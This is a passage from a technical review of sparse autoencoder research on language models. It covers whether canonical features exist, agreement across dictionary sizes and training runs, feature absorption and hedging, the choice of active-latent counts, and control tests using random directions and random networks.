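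Given descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many meta-latents also resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar directions from that dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

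The 55% figure is well above chance. By a rough calculation, four directions chosen from 2,304 could explain only about a tenth of the variance of random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The large dictionary's directions therefore share components, and many of its latents are probably not atomic. But the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and the meta-latents also come from sparse training, so they may not be atomic either.

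Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They leave open whether such canonical features exist. They tested two fairly small language models and no dictionaries with millions of latents, so their results are stronger evidence that the tested dictionaries don't contain a canonical set of features than that no such set exists.

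### Agreement between training runs

Results on agreement between dictionaries of the same size seem to conflict. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. But Nelson and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, as evidence that even SAEs with the same dictionary can activate very different latents.

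Part of the gap may come from how a match is defined. Leask and colleagues looked for the nearest latent in the other dictionary, and several latents can have the same nearest neighbour. If one dictionary has ten latents for kinds of legal text and another has a single latent in the middle of them, all ten could count as matched, whereas one-to-one matching would match only one of them.

A cutoff of 0.7 is also lenient, since it allows the two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. In the lightning example, each wrong direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a true one, so a researcher using this cutoff would count both features as found.

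Dictionary size probably affects agreement too. Peng and colleagues found that latents that fire more often are more likely to have matches in other dictionaries. A larger dictionary has room for more latents that rarely fire, and these get fewer training examples, so agreement should be lower on average.

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement on directions and on active latents separately. They trained several SAEs, each with 4,096 latents and 40 active at once, from different random starts on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in another and compared which latents were active on the same inputs.

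They also tried three changes to the standard TopK design, adding one at a time. They first let latents take negative values, then added a penalty that pushes latents active together toward perpendicular directions, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. For comparison, they made artificial data by summing a few of 4,096 random directions. The table converts their overlap scores on Pythia into the approximate number of shared active latents.

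| SAE design | Cosine similarity of partners, artificial data | Cosine similarity of partners, Pythia | Active latents in common, of 40, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.81 | 23 | 0.166 |
| + negative values | 0.94 | 0.87 | 31 | 0.177 |
| + perpendicularity penalty | 0.93 | 0.86 | 28 | 0.179 |
| + five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.80 | 22 | 0.148 |

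On Pythia, two standard SAEs learn fairly similar directions but share only a little over half of their active latents on a typical input. Allowing latents to take negative values helps the most. The standard design scores low on artificial data partly because the true values there are often negative and its latents can't be.

The five-step encoder makes training runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data, where the true features exist by construction, but on Pythia it gives the least agreement despite having the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suggest that training has trouble finding the best solution. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, so many dictionaries fit them about equally well. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a dictionary with lower reconstruction error isn't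 necessarily more stable.

Two dictionaries can also differ in their individual latents and still capture the same larger unit. In the lightning example, the true pair of directions and the wrong pair span the same plane. If a network's units have several dimensions, as the weekday circle may, different runs could divide the same subspace differently. Comparing latents one by one would then make the dictionaries look less stable than comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span.

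### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues give the most direct reply to the case against a canonical set. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most k of M fixed directions, that the data are rich, and that different sparse combinations give clearly different activations. They call the features in this sum atomic. They then consider any other dictionary of N directions that meets the same requirement on sparse combinations and reconstructs every activation with at most ℓ latents active. Their theorem has three parts:

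- ℓ can't be smaller than k, however large the dictionary is.
- If N is smaller than M, ℓ must be at least 2k.
- If N = M and ℓ = k, the dictionary is the atomic one, apart from the order of its directions.

The hardest part of the proof is showing that a dictionary with fewer than 2k active latents needs at least M directions. Peng and colleagues link each atomic direction to the directions in the other dictionary that reconstruct it. They then use Hall's theorem, a result about pairing members of two groups, to show that each atomic direction can be paired with a different direction from those linked to it.

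The theorem's richness assumption fails in the coloured-shapes example if the strengths of "blue" and "square" never vary. A single "blue square" direction can then reconstruct every blue square, so a dictionary with nine latents needs only one active latent, while the six-latent dictionary needs two. If the strengths vary separately, the activations for blue squares fill a two-dimensional region, and no single direction can reconstruct them all. So it matters whether real features vary in strength independently, as well as whether they occur in different combinations.

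The theorem also allows less economical dictionaries. Adding a direction for "cat plus car" to the atomic dictionary would still allow it to reconstruct everything, so the atomic dictionary is unique only among the efficient ones. Preferring the most efficient dictionary is a form of the shortest-description definition of a feature, and it has the same weakness. Peng and colleagues concede that some readers might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis it depends on.

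Their second main result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Let p₁ be the share of inputs on which the most common feature is active, p₂ the share for the next most common, and so on. A well-trained dictionary of size N approximately recovers feature i if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=N+1}^{M} p_j$$

for some constant C. The sum is the total frequency of all the features beyond the N most common. As N grows the sum shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover more features while keeping those that smaller ones had found. The proof requires exactly k active features on every input, the same k in the dictionary, and no feature that always comes with another.

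Peng and colleagues illustrate the principle with a tree beside a pavement. Someone who always saw the two together might save space by using one word for both. But to describe a tree elsewhere, they would have to combine that word with another that meant "no pavement", and separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would then work better. Independent variation therefore favors atomic features, even when the vocabulary is limited.

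The guarantee covers few features. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls as 1/i², the number covered grows only as √N, where N is the number of latents in the dictionary. Ignoring constants, the guarantee covers 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share.

### Tests across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts. They used 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

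As the theory predicts, many latents persisted as the dictionaries grew. When the researchers compared directions at a cutoff of 0.7, 73% of the 4,096 latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary (given earlier as about 70%). When they compared the inputs that activate each latent instead, 60% and 66% persisted. They required one-to-one matches between each pair of dictionaries, so the result can't be explained by several latents sharing the same nearest neighbour.

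Dictionaries trained on different datasets also overlapped, with 26% to 59% of directions matching across pairs of datasets, including one pair in which only one dataset drew on Wikipedia. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation without assuming sparsity, gave a median match of 1% and a maximum of 15%. This suggests that similar data alone don't explain the overlap. The overlap could still come from a bias shared by SAEs, since SAEs produced all the other dictionaries.

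The most surprising prediction was that broad features lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested this with inputs that begin with particular letters. The table shows the share of inputs that activated the latent that best tracks an initial "a" at each of three dictionary sizes.

| Latents in the Gemini dictionary | Inputs beginning "ab" | Inputs beginning "ap" | Inputs beginning "as" |
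|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain the pattern by proposing that some latents are "molecules", whose directions mix those of several atomic latents. If the dictionary has room for only one latent, it learns a blend that fires for the whole family. With a little more room, it learns latents such as "a plus ab" and "a plus ap", none of which covers the whole family. With enough room, it can represent "a", "ab" and "ap" separately.

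The number of active latents matters as well as dictionary size. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. They suspect that an overly tight limit on active latents causes much of the splitting that researchers see. This seems plausible, because a molecule represents two features with one active latent.

Molecules could also explain the meta-SAE results. If many latents are "San Francisco plus a landmark", their directions share a component that a meta-SAE can extract. This sharing should disappear in a dictionary with enough latents and enough of them active. Some evidence supports this. The median cosine similarity between latents for different beginnings of words fell from 0.144 with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

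Peng and colleagues also tested place names and biological species, and on average the two largest dictionaries recovered every level of each hierarchy best. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dorrell's result that a feature and its parent can't coexist in an optimal dictionary, because the objectives differ. Dorrell's penalises the sum of the latents' values, while Peng and colleagues set a maximum number of active latents, with no penalty below it. Whether a dictionary includes both "dog" and "labrador" may therefore depend on the objective as much as on the network.

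For hierarchies, the theory also doesn't identify a full dictionary. Suppose "dog" has direction (1, 0), "labrador" has direction (0, 1), and each has a value of 1, so the activation is (1, 1). Another dictionary could produce the same activation by giving "dog" a value of 2 and "labrador" the direction (−1, 1). Both dictionaries have the same latents active on the same inputs, so both could carry the same labels. But steering the network along the second dictionary's "labrador" direction would also push it away from "dog", which the first dictionary's would not do.

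These tests are good evidence that SAEs of different sizes share many latents, and they weaken the view that larger dictionaries just divide everything more finely. They are weaker evidence for a canonical set of features. About 30% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries did not persist, and the theory doesn't predict a particular percentage. The tests also used embedding models, which give one vector for a whole text, while most SAEs for language models work on activations for single tokens. Peng and colleagues say the natural next step is to test those activations.

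They also compared the largest dictionaries of the two models. About 11,000 latents, or 8%, had a match whose values correlated at 0.7 or higher, and about 27,000 had one at 0.5 or higher. The shared latents included trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in computer code. They speculate that different models draw from a common set of atomic features, but an 8% overlap is only slight support for that.

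### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues also call their units atoms but use a different test. Their atoms are nearly perpendicular directions that rebuild activations from a few active units at a time. They measure how close to perpendicular the directions are with an adjusted dot product, because a network can stretch or rotate its activation space and compensate in the next layer, which can change the ordinary angles between directions without changing the network's outputs.

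They give each dictionary two scores. Fidelity is its explained variance, and stability comes from the classical uniqueness condition:

$$q^* = \sup\left\{q : \mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q - 1}\right\}$$

Here μ_q is the overlap between directions at quantile q, and K_q is the number of active units at that quantile. The score is 1 if the condition holds even for the largest overlap and the largest number of active units.

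Hu, Cao and colleagues propose an SAE with separate learned thresholds for positive and negative values. They tested it on eight combinations of model and dataset, with models that included language models and image generators, and its average stability was above 0.98 in all eight. TopK SAEs mostly scored between about 0.4 and 0.55. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, more stable dictionaries also tended to have latents with clearer single meanings (rank correlation 0.71).

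This score measures how distinguishable the directions within a single dictionary are, and so whether an activation has only one sparse description in terms of them. This kind of stability differs from agreement between training runs, since two runs could produce completely different dictionaries that both score 1. The wrong directions in the lightning example would also score well if they were distinct enough. A score slightly below 1 doesn't fully guarantee a single sparse description, because the classical condition must hold for every pair of directions and the score leaves out the most extreme cases.

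Their theorem on identifying atoms has a similar limit. It shows that an SAE with suitable thresholds reconstructs activations exactly if its directions are already the true ones, but not that training leads to those directions or that no others would give exact reconstruction.

The paper offers some evidence on how atoms relate to human concepts. It compares atoms with sememes, the basic units of meaning that experts use to describe words in the HowNet database. Only about 1% of sememes corresponded to a single atom, and most needed more than six atoms from different layers. If the atoms really are indivisible, features that people find natural are often composites. But the researchers searched for the combination of atoms that best matched each sememe, so combinations were bound to match somewhat better than single atoms.

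### How to tell a missing set from a hidden one

Dictionaries might contain different features because no canonical set exists, or because one exists and current methods recover it poorly. Comparing more pairs of ordinary dictionaries won't show which explanation is right, because the dictionaries would differ either way. A better experiment would measure whether the differences disappear as dictionaries approach the best achievable loss.

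Researchers could train many dictionaries on one layer of a language model from different random starts, using the same size and number of active latents in each comparison. They could then repeat this with more latents, more data and stronger optimisation. If a canonical set exists and the activations identify it, the dictionaries with the lowest loss should converge. If there is no canonical set, dictionaries should continue to disagree even when their losses are equally low and further training doesn't help. The Pythia results slightly favour the second outcome, but they compare different encoders and can't show how close each one came to its lowest possible loss.

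The experiment would need two kinds of artificial data as controls. The first would contain known features that match the real ones as closely as possible in frequency, hierarchy and co-occurrence. If the method failed to recover those, its failure on a language model would be only weak evidence against a single correct set. The second would match the overall variation of real activations but contain no sparse features, to show how much agreement the method produces when there are none to find.

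The researchers would also have to search for inputs that separate latents which usually occur together, like the text with lightning but no thunder, and compare subspaces as well as single latents. Comparing only single latents could miss a canonical set of planes.

Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on the best of these dictionaries would test whether their latents are atomic. If the atomic theory is right, a meta-SAE should explain much less than 55% of the variance once a dictionary has enough latents and enough of them are active. If larger dictionaries mostly combine features to use fewer active latents, as Leask and colleagues propose, the variance explained should stay high.

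## How sparse training splits, merges and hides features

A dictionary that misrepresents the features sometimes has a lower loss than one that matches them, so an SAE can learn the wrong latents even when training reaches the lowest possible loss. Researchers can demonstrate this with artificial activations built from known features.

### Absorption

Suppose a network has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Whenever "short" is present, so is "starts with S", but not the other way round. The general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) proved that an SAE can lower its loss by switching off the parent's latent whenever the child is present. They call this "feature absorption".

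Let w₁ be the parent's direction and w₂ the child's. The two are perpendicular and have length one, and each feature has a value of 1 when present. The proof considers dictionaries with two latents that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

$$u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \qquad u_2 = w_2, \qquad d_1 = w_1, \qquad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

Here u₁ and u₂ are the encoder's rows, d₁ and d₂ are the latents' directions, and there are no offsets. At δ = 0, the latents match the features exactly. As δ rises, the child's latent takes on more of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent responds less when the child is present.

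| Input | Share of inputs | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 30% | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| Both | 10% | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The latents' values sum to 0.3 + 0.1(2 − δ) on average, which falls from 0.50 at δ = 0 to 0.40 at δ = 1. Any sparsity penalty is therefore lower for full absorption than for the correct dictionary.

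Part of this gain comes from making d₂ longer. If every direction must have length one, as in a standard SAE, the child's latent needs a value of √(1 + δ²) instead of 1. The average at δ = 1 is then 0.3 + 0.1 × √2, or about 0.44, which is still below 0.50.

The proof compares only the dictionaries in this family, so it doesn't show that absorption gives the lowest possible loss. But when Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on four perpendicular features, they recovered all four if the features were independent and showed absorption if one was the child of another. Because the features were perpendicular, absorption doesn't require superposition. Absorption also helps explain Dorrell's result that the standard loss can't keep "dog" and "labrador" as separate overlapping latents.

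Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, its latent typically dropped to about 0.2 in the child's presence instead of to zero, because the child's latent alone can't represent two separate strengths. When the child appeared without the parent in 5% of its appearances, the parent's latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption still helps them because it frees an active latent to represent another feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in an SAE with an average of two active latents per input. Their artificial data had an average of 2.14 active features per input, so the SAE had slightly too few active latents to represent them all.

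### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B by prompting it to give the first letters of words. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation at the word, then found the SAE latent that best matched the probe. They used the public SAEs from Lieberum and colleagues, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of these SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes.

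One latent in layer 3 appears to track "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are on S-words with the share of S-words it fires on, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short"; a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributes about as much along the probe's direction.

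Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the answer "S" by more than 6 relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing any other latent changed this relative score by less than 0.5. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on information about the letter S that the dictionary had placed in the "short" latent.

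To estimate how common this is, they counted a word as a case of absorption if it met three conditions:

- The probe identifies the letter, but all of the letter's main latents are silent.
- Removing one other latent affects the answer by at least 1.0 more than removing any other.
- That latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe gets right. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

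These rates are probably too low because they miss partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. However, the researchers chose the measure's thresholds by hand and did not estimate its false positive rate. The measure also stops working around layer 18 of Gemma, where the model has already copied the letter to the position of its answer. A version without the removal step would work in every layer, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the absorbed information.

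Spelling may also be unusually prone to absorption because every word has exactly one first letter, so a latent for a single word fires only where the feature for that letter is also present. Absorption rates for other properties could be quite different.

Absorption is hard to notice because the inputs that most strongly activate the parent's latent still look like correct examples of the parent feature. A monitor based on a "deception" latent could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents. Steering can also fail unevenly. When Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's, the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

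### Splitting without finer structure

Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent split into three latents in a larger dictionary, and these corresponded to real differences in the text. The spelling experiment similarly had separate latents for capital "L" and lowercase "l". Such splits do little harm, but latents can also split when there is no finer structure to find.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration by Makelov and colleagues that uses points scattered evenly around two centres in 100 dimensions. The natural dictionary for these data has two latents, one for each centre, but a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so collecting more wouldn't change the result.

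A rough calculation shows how extra latents can lower the squared error by more than they add to the penalty. Suppose the points scatter around their centres with a standard deviation of one in every dimension, and the dictionary has 1,000 random directions perpendicular to both centres. For a typical point, the largest dot product between the scatter and any of these directions is about 3.2. If λ is 2, activating the corresponding latent at 2.2 lowers the squared error by about 9 and adds only 4.4 to the penalty. The latent then fires on points that have only random scatter in common.

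Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small. On a task about names in sentences, the dictionary spread a yes-or-no property of a name's position over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets barely overlapped. These latents could reflect unrecognised distinctions, but Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the latents have different effects on the model. Until one does, it is safer to count them as one feature. The same caution applies to the local latents that cover a curved feature.

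### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, it mixes the features without latents into the latents of correlated features. Ideally, it would ignore the features without latents and represent the rest correctly.

In this example, the parent from before appears alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. There is only one latent, and it uses the same direction to read and to write. If this latent matches the parent exactly, it misses the child on 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting its direction about 17 degrees toward the child lowers the error to about 0.07, because the latent then recovers part of the child when both are present, though it reconstructs the parent slightly less well when the parent is alone.

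A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this hedging, because the child feature never appears without the parent, so a parent latent that includes some of the child fires on no additional inputs. Hedging can also occur without a strict hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent for one can include some of the other, though a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they occur together less often than chance, the latent includes a negative amount of the other feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

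In these examples, adding a second latent fixes hedging if the two features are only correlated. If one feature is the child of the other, the second latent replaces hedging with absorption. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce hedging and increase absorption.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should lose the parts that now belong to the new latents. They compared the changes with those in a copy that received the same extra training without new latents. Hedging was far more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

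In one example, they added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links, which fits the theory well. The overall measure is less convincing, because it subtracts only the change along random directions. Training probably moves latents mostly along directions in which activations vary, and the new latents are likely to lie along such directions even without hedging.

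### Too few or too many active latents

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations at the same L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that some values of L0 are wrong. They created artificial data from 50 features with perpendicular directions, with an average of 11 features active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. An SAE with an L0 of 18 learned many correct latents and some that mixed features together, while every latent was a mixture at an L0 of 5.

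The mixtures give a better reconstruction. At an L0 of 5, the learned dictionary has an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true one, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction would reject the true dictionary.

Starting an SAE with the correct dictionary doesn't help either if its L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that small changes to the true dictionary can then always reduce the error. In a test with five features and a true L0 of 2, lowering the SAE's L0 to 1.8 spoiled a dictionary that started out correct. Correcting L0 during training worked only when it started too high. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 recovered the features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

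Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions, which should be higher if many latents contain parts of the same features. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at detecting named concepts at an L0 of about 200. Since many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

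That is plausible, but the best L0 may depend on the feature. In layer 12 of Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. In the spelling experiment, the best first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. Rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest values. That experiment tested single latents in a different type of SAE, so it doesn't directly contradict the figure of 200.

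Greater sparsity may also fail to separate features as researchers hope. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that sparser SAEs concentrated more of their activity in a few dominant latents for 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and SAE design in GPT-2 small. In some of the hundreds of SAEs they evaluated, the dominant latents were also harder to interpret and more redundant.

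### Latents that seem exclusive to one model

These problems can also mislead researchers about how two models differ. A crosscoder can compare two models, such as one model before and after further training. Each latent then has one value but two directions, one in each model. If one direction has almost no length, the latent appears to represent something only the other model has learned.

Shi and colleagues report that a series of crosscoder studies, by Lindsey and colleagues in 2024 and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in 2025, traced some of these exclusive latents to the loss. A small example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the first model and 0.15 in the second, and its latent has a value of 1. If the penalty is λ times the combined length of the two directions, x and y, the loss is

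$$(1-x)^2 + (0.15-y)^2 + \lambda(x+y)$$

With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at x = 0.8 and y = 0. Representing the feature fully in the second model would add 0.06 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only about 0.02 to the squared error. The latent therefore looks exclusive to the first model even though both models have the feature.

The studies did not estimate how many exclusive latents were artefacts. Training with a revised loss still revealed the expected difference in behaviour, so at least some of the differences were real. One check would be to refit the latent's direction in the second model without any penalty. If the fitted direction is clearly longer than zero on new inputs, the latent isn't exclusive.

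### Remedies and their assumptions

Matryoshka SAEs are the main attempt to prevent absorption. They divide the latents into nested portions, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose the smallest portion contains only the parent feature's latent. If that latent does not activate when the parent and child features are both present, the portion's squared error on those inputs rises from 1 to 2. Absorption then lowers the total loss only if the sparsity penalty is large.

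However, that smallest portion now has one latent for two features, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore propose giving the inner portions less weight. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder direction and absorption subtracts some, so with the right weight the two errors roughly cancel. A weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary for a parent with three equally common children, but when the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

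Researchers trained SAEs with five portions on Gemma 2 2B, giving each portion 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better than standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks. However, larger weights did better on a test of removing misleading concepts, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

Matryoshka training assumes that general features belong in the early latents and that the portions have suitable sizes. Shi and colleagues note that this builds a hierarchy into the dictionary whether or not the network uses one. Finding general latents in the first portion is therefore weak evidence that the network organises its features hierarchically.

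Raising L0 is a simpler remedy, consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that broad features stopped disappearing at intermediate dictionary sizes when the SAEs had more active latents. JumpReLU SAEs may also help because they can set a separate threshold for each latent. On the artificial data with 11 active features, their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

Choosing the L0 that makes the dictionary's directions as dissimilar as possible assumes that the network's own feature directions are nearly perpendicular. That may be false for correlated features, as it was for the months in Prieto and colleagues' small network. A dictionary whose directions overlap less than the network's would also be wrong.

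Researchers can also look for absorption after training by comparing the encoder and decoder directions of the parent's latent. Absorption leaves a negative amount of the child feature in the encoder direction but not in the decoder direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest using such mismatches to reconstruct feature hierarchies, but warn that the mismatches could have other causes.

### When the network itself merges features

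A merged latent is a mistake only if the network keeps the features separate. The artificial examples are built that way, but a trained network might merge correlated features itself, for example by using a single direction for "lightning" and "thunder". Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary with one latent for both would then describe the network correctly, even though the text contains two properties.

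Deciding between these possibilities again requires texts that mention only lightning or only thunder. If no readout can tell the activations for the two kinds of text apart, the network has merged the properties at that layer. If a readout can, the network may still not treat them as separate features, since the activations could differ just because the texts contain different words.

Researchers could settle the question by replacing the part of the activation that distinguishes lightning from thunder, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the model's predictions change to suit thunder. If they do, later layers use the difference, which a dictionary with only one latent for both has lost. If several such interventions have no effect, the merged latent is probably the better description.

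The "short" example has evidence of this kind. The probe's direction for S works across many words, and the "short" latent affected the spelling answer only through that direction. The gap in the "starts with S" latent is therefore a fault in the dictionary. The evidence for hedging in the "rel" latent is weaker, because it shows only that the latent changed when the dictionary grew, not that Gemma uses the two properties separately.

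As a control, researchers could train small networks on known, correlated features and then train SAEs on the networks' activations. The networks' weights would show which features the networks themselves had merged, so researchers could measure how much of the merging in a dictionary comes from the SAE.

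## Tests that separate learned features from artefacts

Researchers usually work out what a latent does by reading the inputs on which it is most active. A common theme in these inputs is not enough to show that the network learned to represent it, because the strongest examples for a randomly chosen direction can look just as coherent. Researchers therefore need controls, in which they apply the same procedure where there is nothing learned to find, or where they already know the answer, and compare the results.

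### Random directions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence that random directions can appear as meaningful as neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and selected the ten sentences in a collection that most strongly activated each neuron or random direction. Two annotators judged whether the ten shared a pattern, without knowing whether they were seeing top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%).

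The patterns also changed with the text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. Each collection covers a different region of activation space, so the furthest neighbourhood differs between collections. BERT learned to group similar sentences, but that doesn't make any particular direction through the groups a feature.

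This control changes only the direction and keeps the network, the text and the annotators the same. The patterns would be evidence about the learned directions if they appeared much more often in those directions than in random ones, but here they did not.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

SAE latents might be expected to do better than neurons, since training chooses their directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs in which one part stays at or near its random starting values. They used three versions:

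- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent, and only the thresholds and the latents' directions are learned.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

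The table shows results for one SAE design with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at once, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the one or five latents most relevant to a concept. Factual editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection, one latent | Concept detection, five latents | Factual editing |
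|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A language model also labelled the latents and scored the labels. The headline scores were 0.87 for the controls and 0.90 for trained SAEs, where guessing would give 0.5. In the detailed results, the soft-frozen version of this design scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

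Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the controls match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Their headline figures use the best control for each measure, and no single control does well on all of them. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent detection and 20 of 30 for editing. But the gaps in detection and label scores are small, so a high score on either is weak evidence that the SAE learned the right directions.

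The soft-frozen control also allows more learning than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction will almost certainly not lie within the permitted distance of any latent's starting direction. A latent is therefore very unlikely to match that feature exactly, but it can match it partially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn, so a soft-frozen latent could fire on the right inputs and point partly in the right direction.

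A stricter version partly addresses this objection. Each latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, so its similarity to such a feature can be at most 0.31. Even then, single-latent detection fell only to 0.64 and editing only to 0.68.

### Networks with random weights

Another control uses the same text, architecture and SAE method, but an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the random copies had similar label scores to those for the trained models and reconstructed activations about as well.

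A random network can produce interpretable latents because text itself has structure. Even with random weights, the same word in the same context always gives the same activation, so an SAE can learn a latent for "Friday". That latent would correctly describe something the network represents but did not learn. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine baseline. They also recommend measuring how abstract a latent is, because an average label score doesn't distinguish a latent for one word from a latent for sarcasm.

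Bricken and colleagues, however, ran a version of this experiment on their one-layer model and found the latents much less interpretable when the weights were random. A critic of the later work recalled that dictionaries trained on the same model from different starting points had similar directions, but dictionaries for trained and random models did not. These findings are compatible with similar average scores, because two dictionaries can be equally easy to label and still contain different latents.

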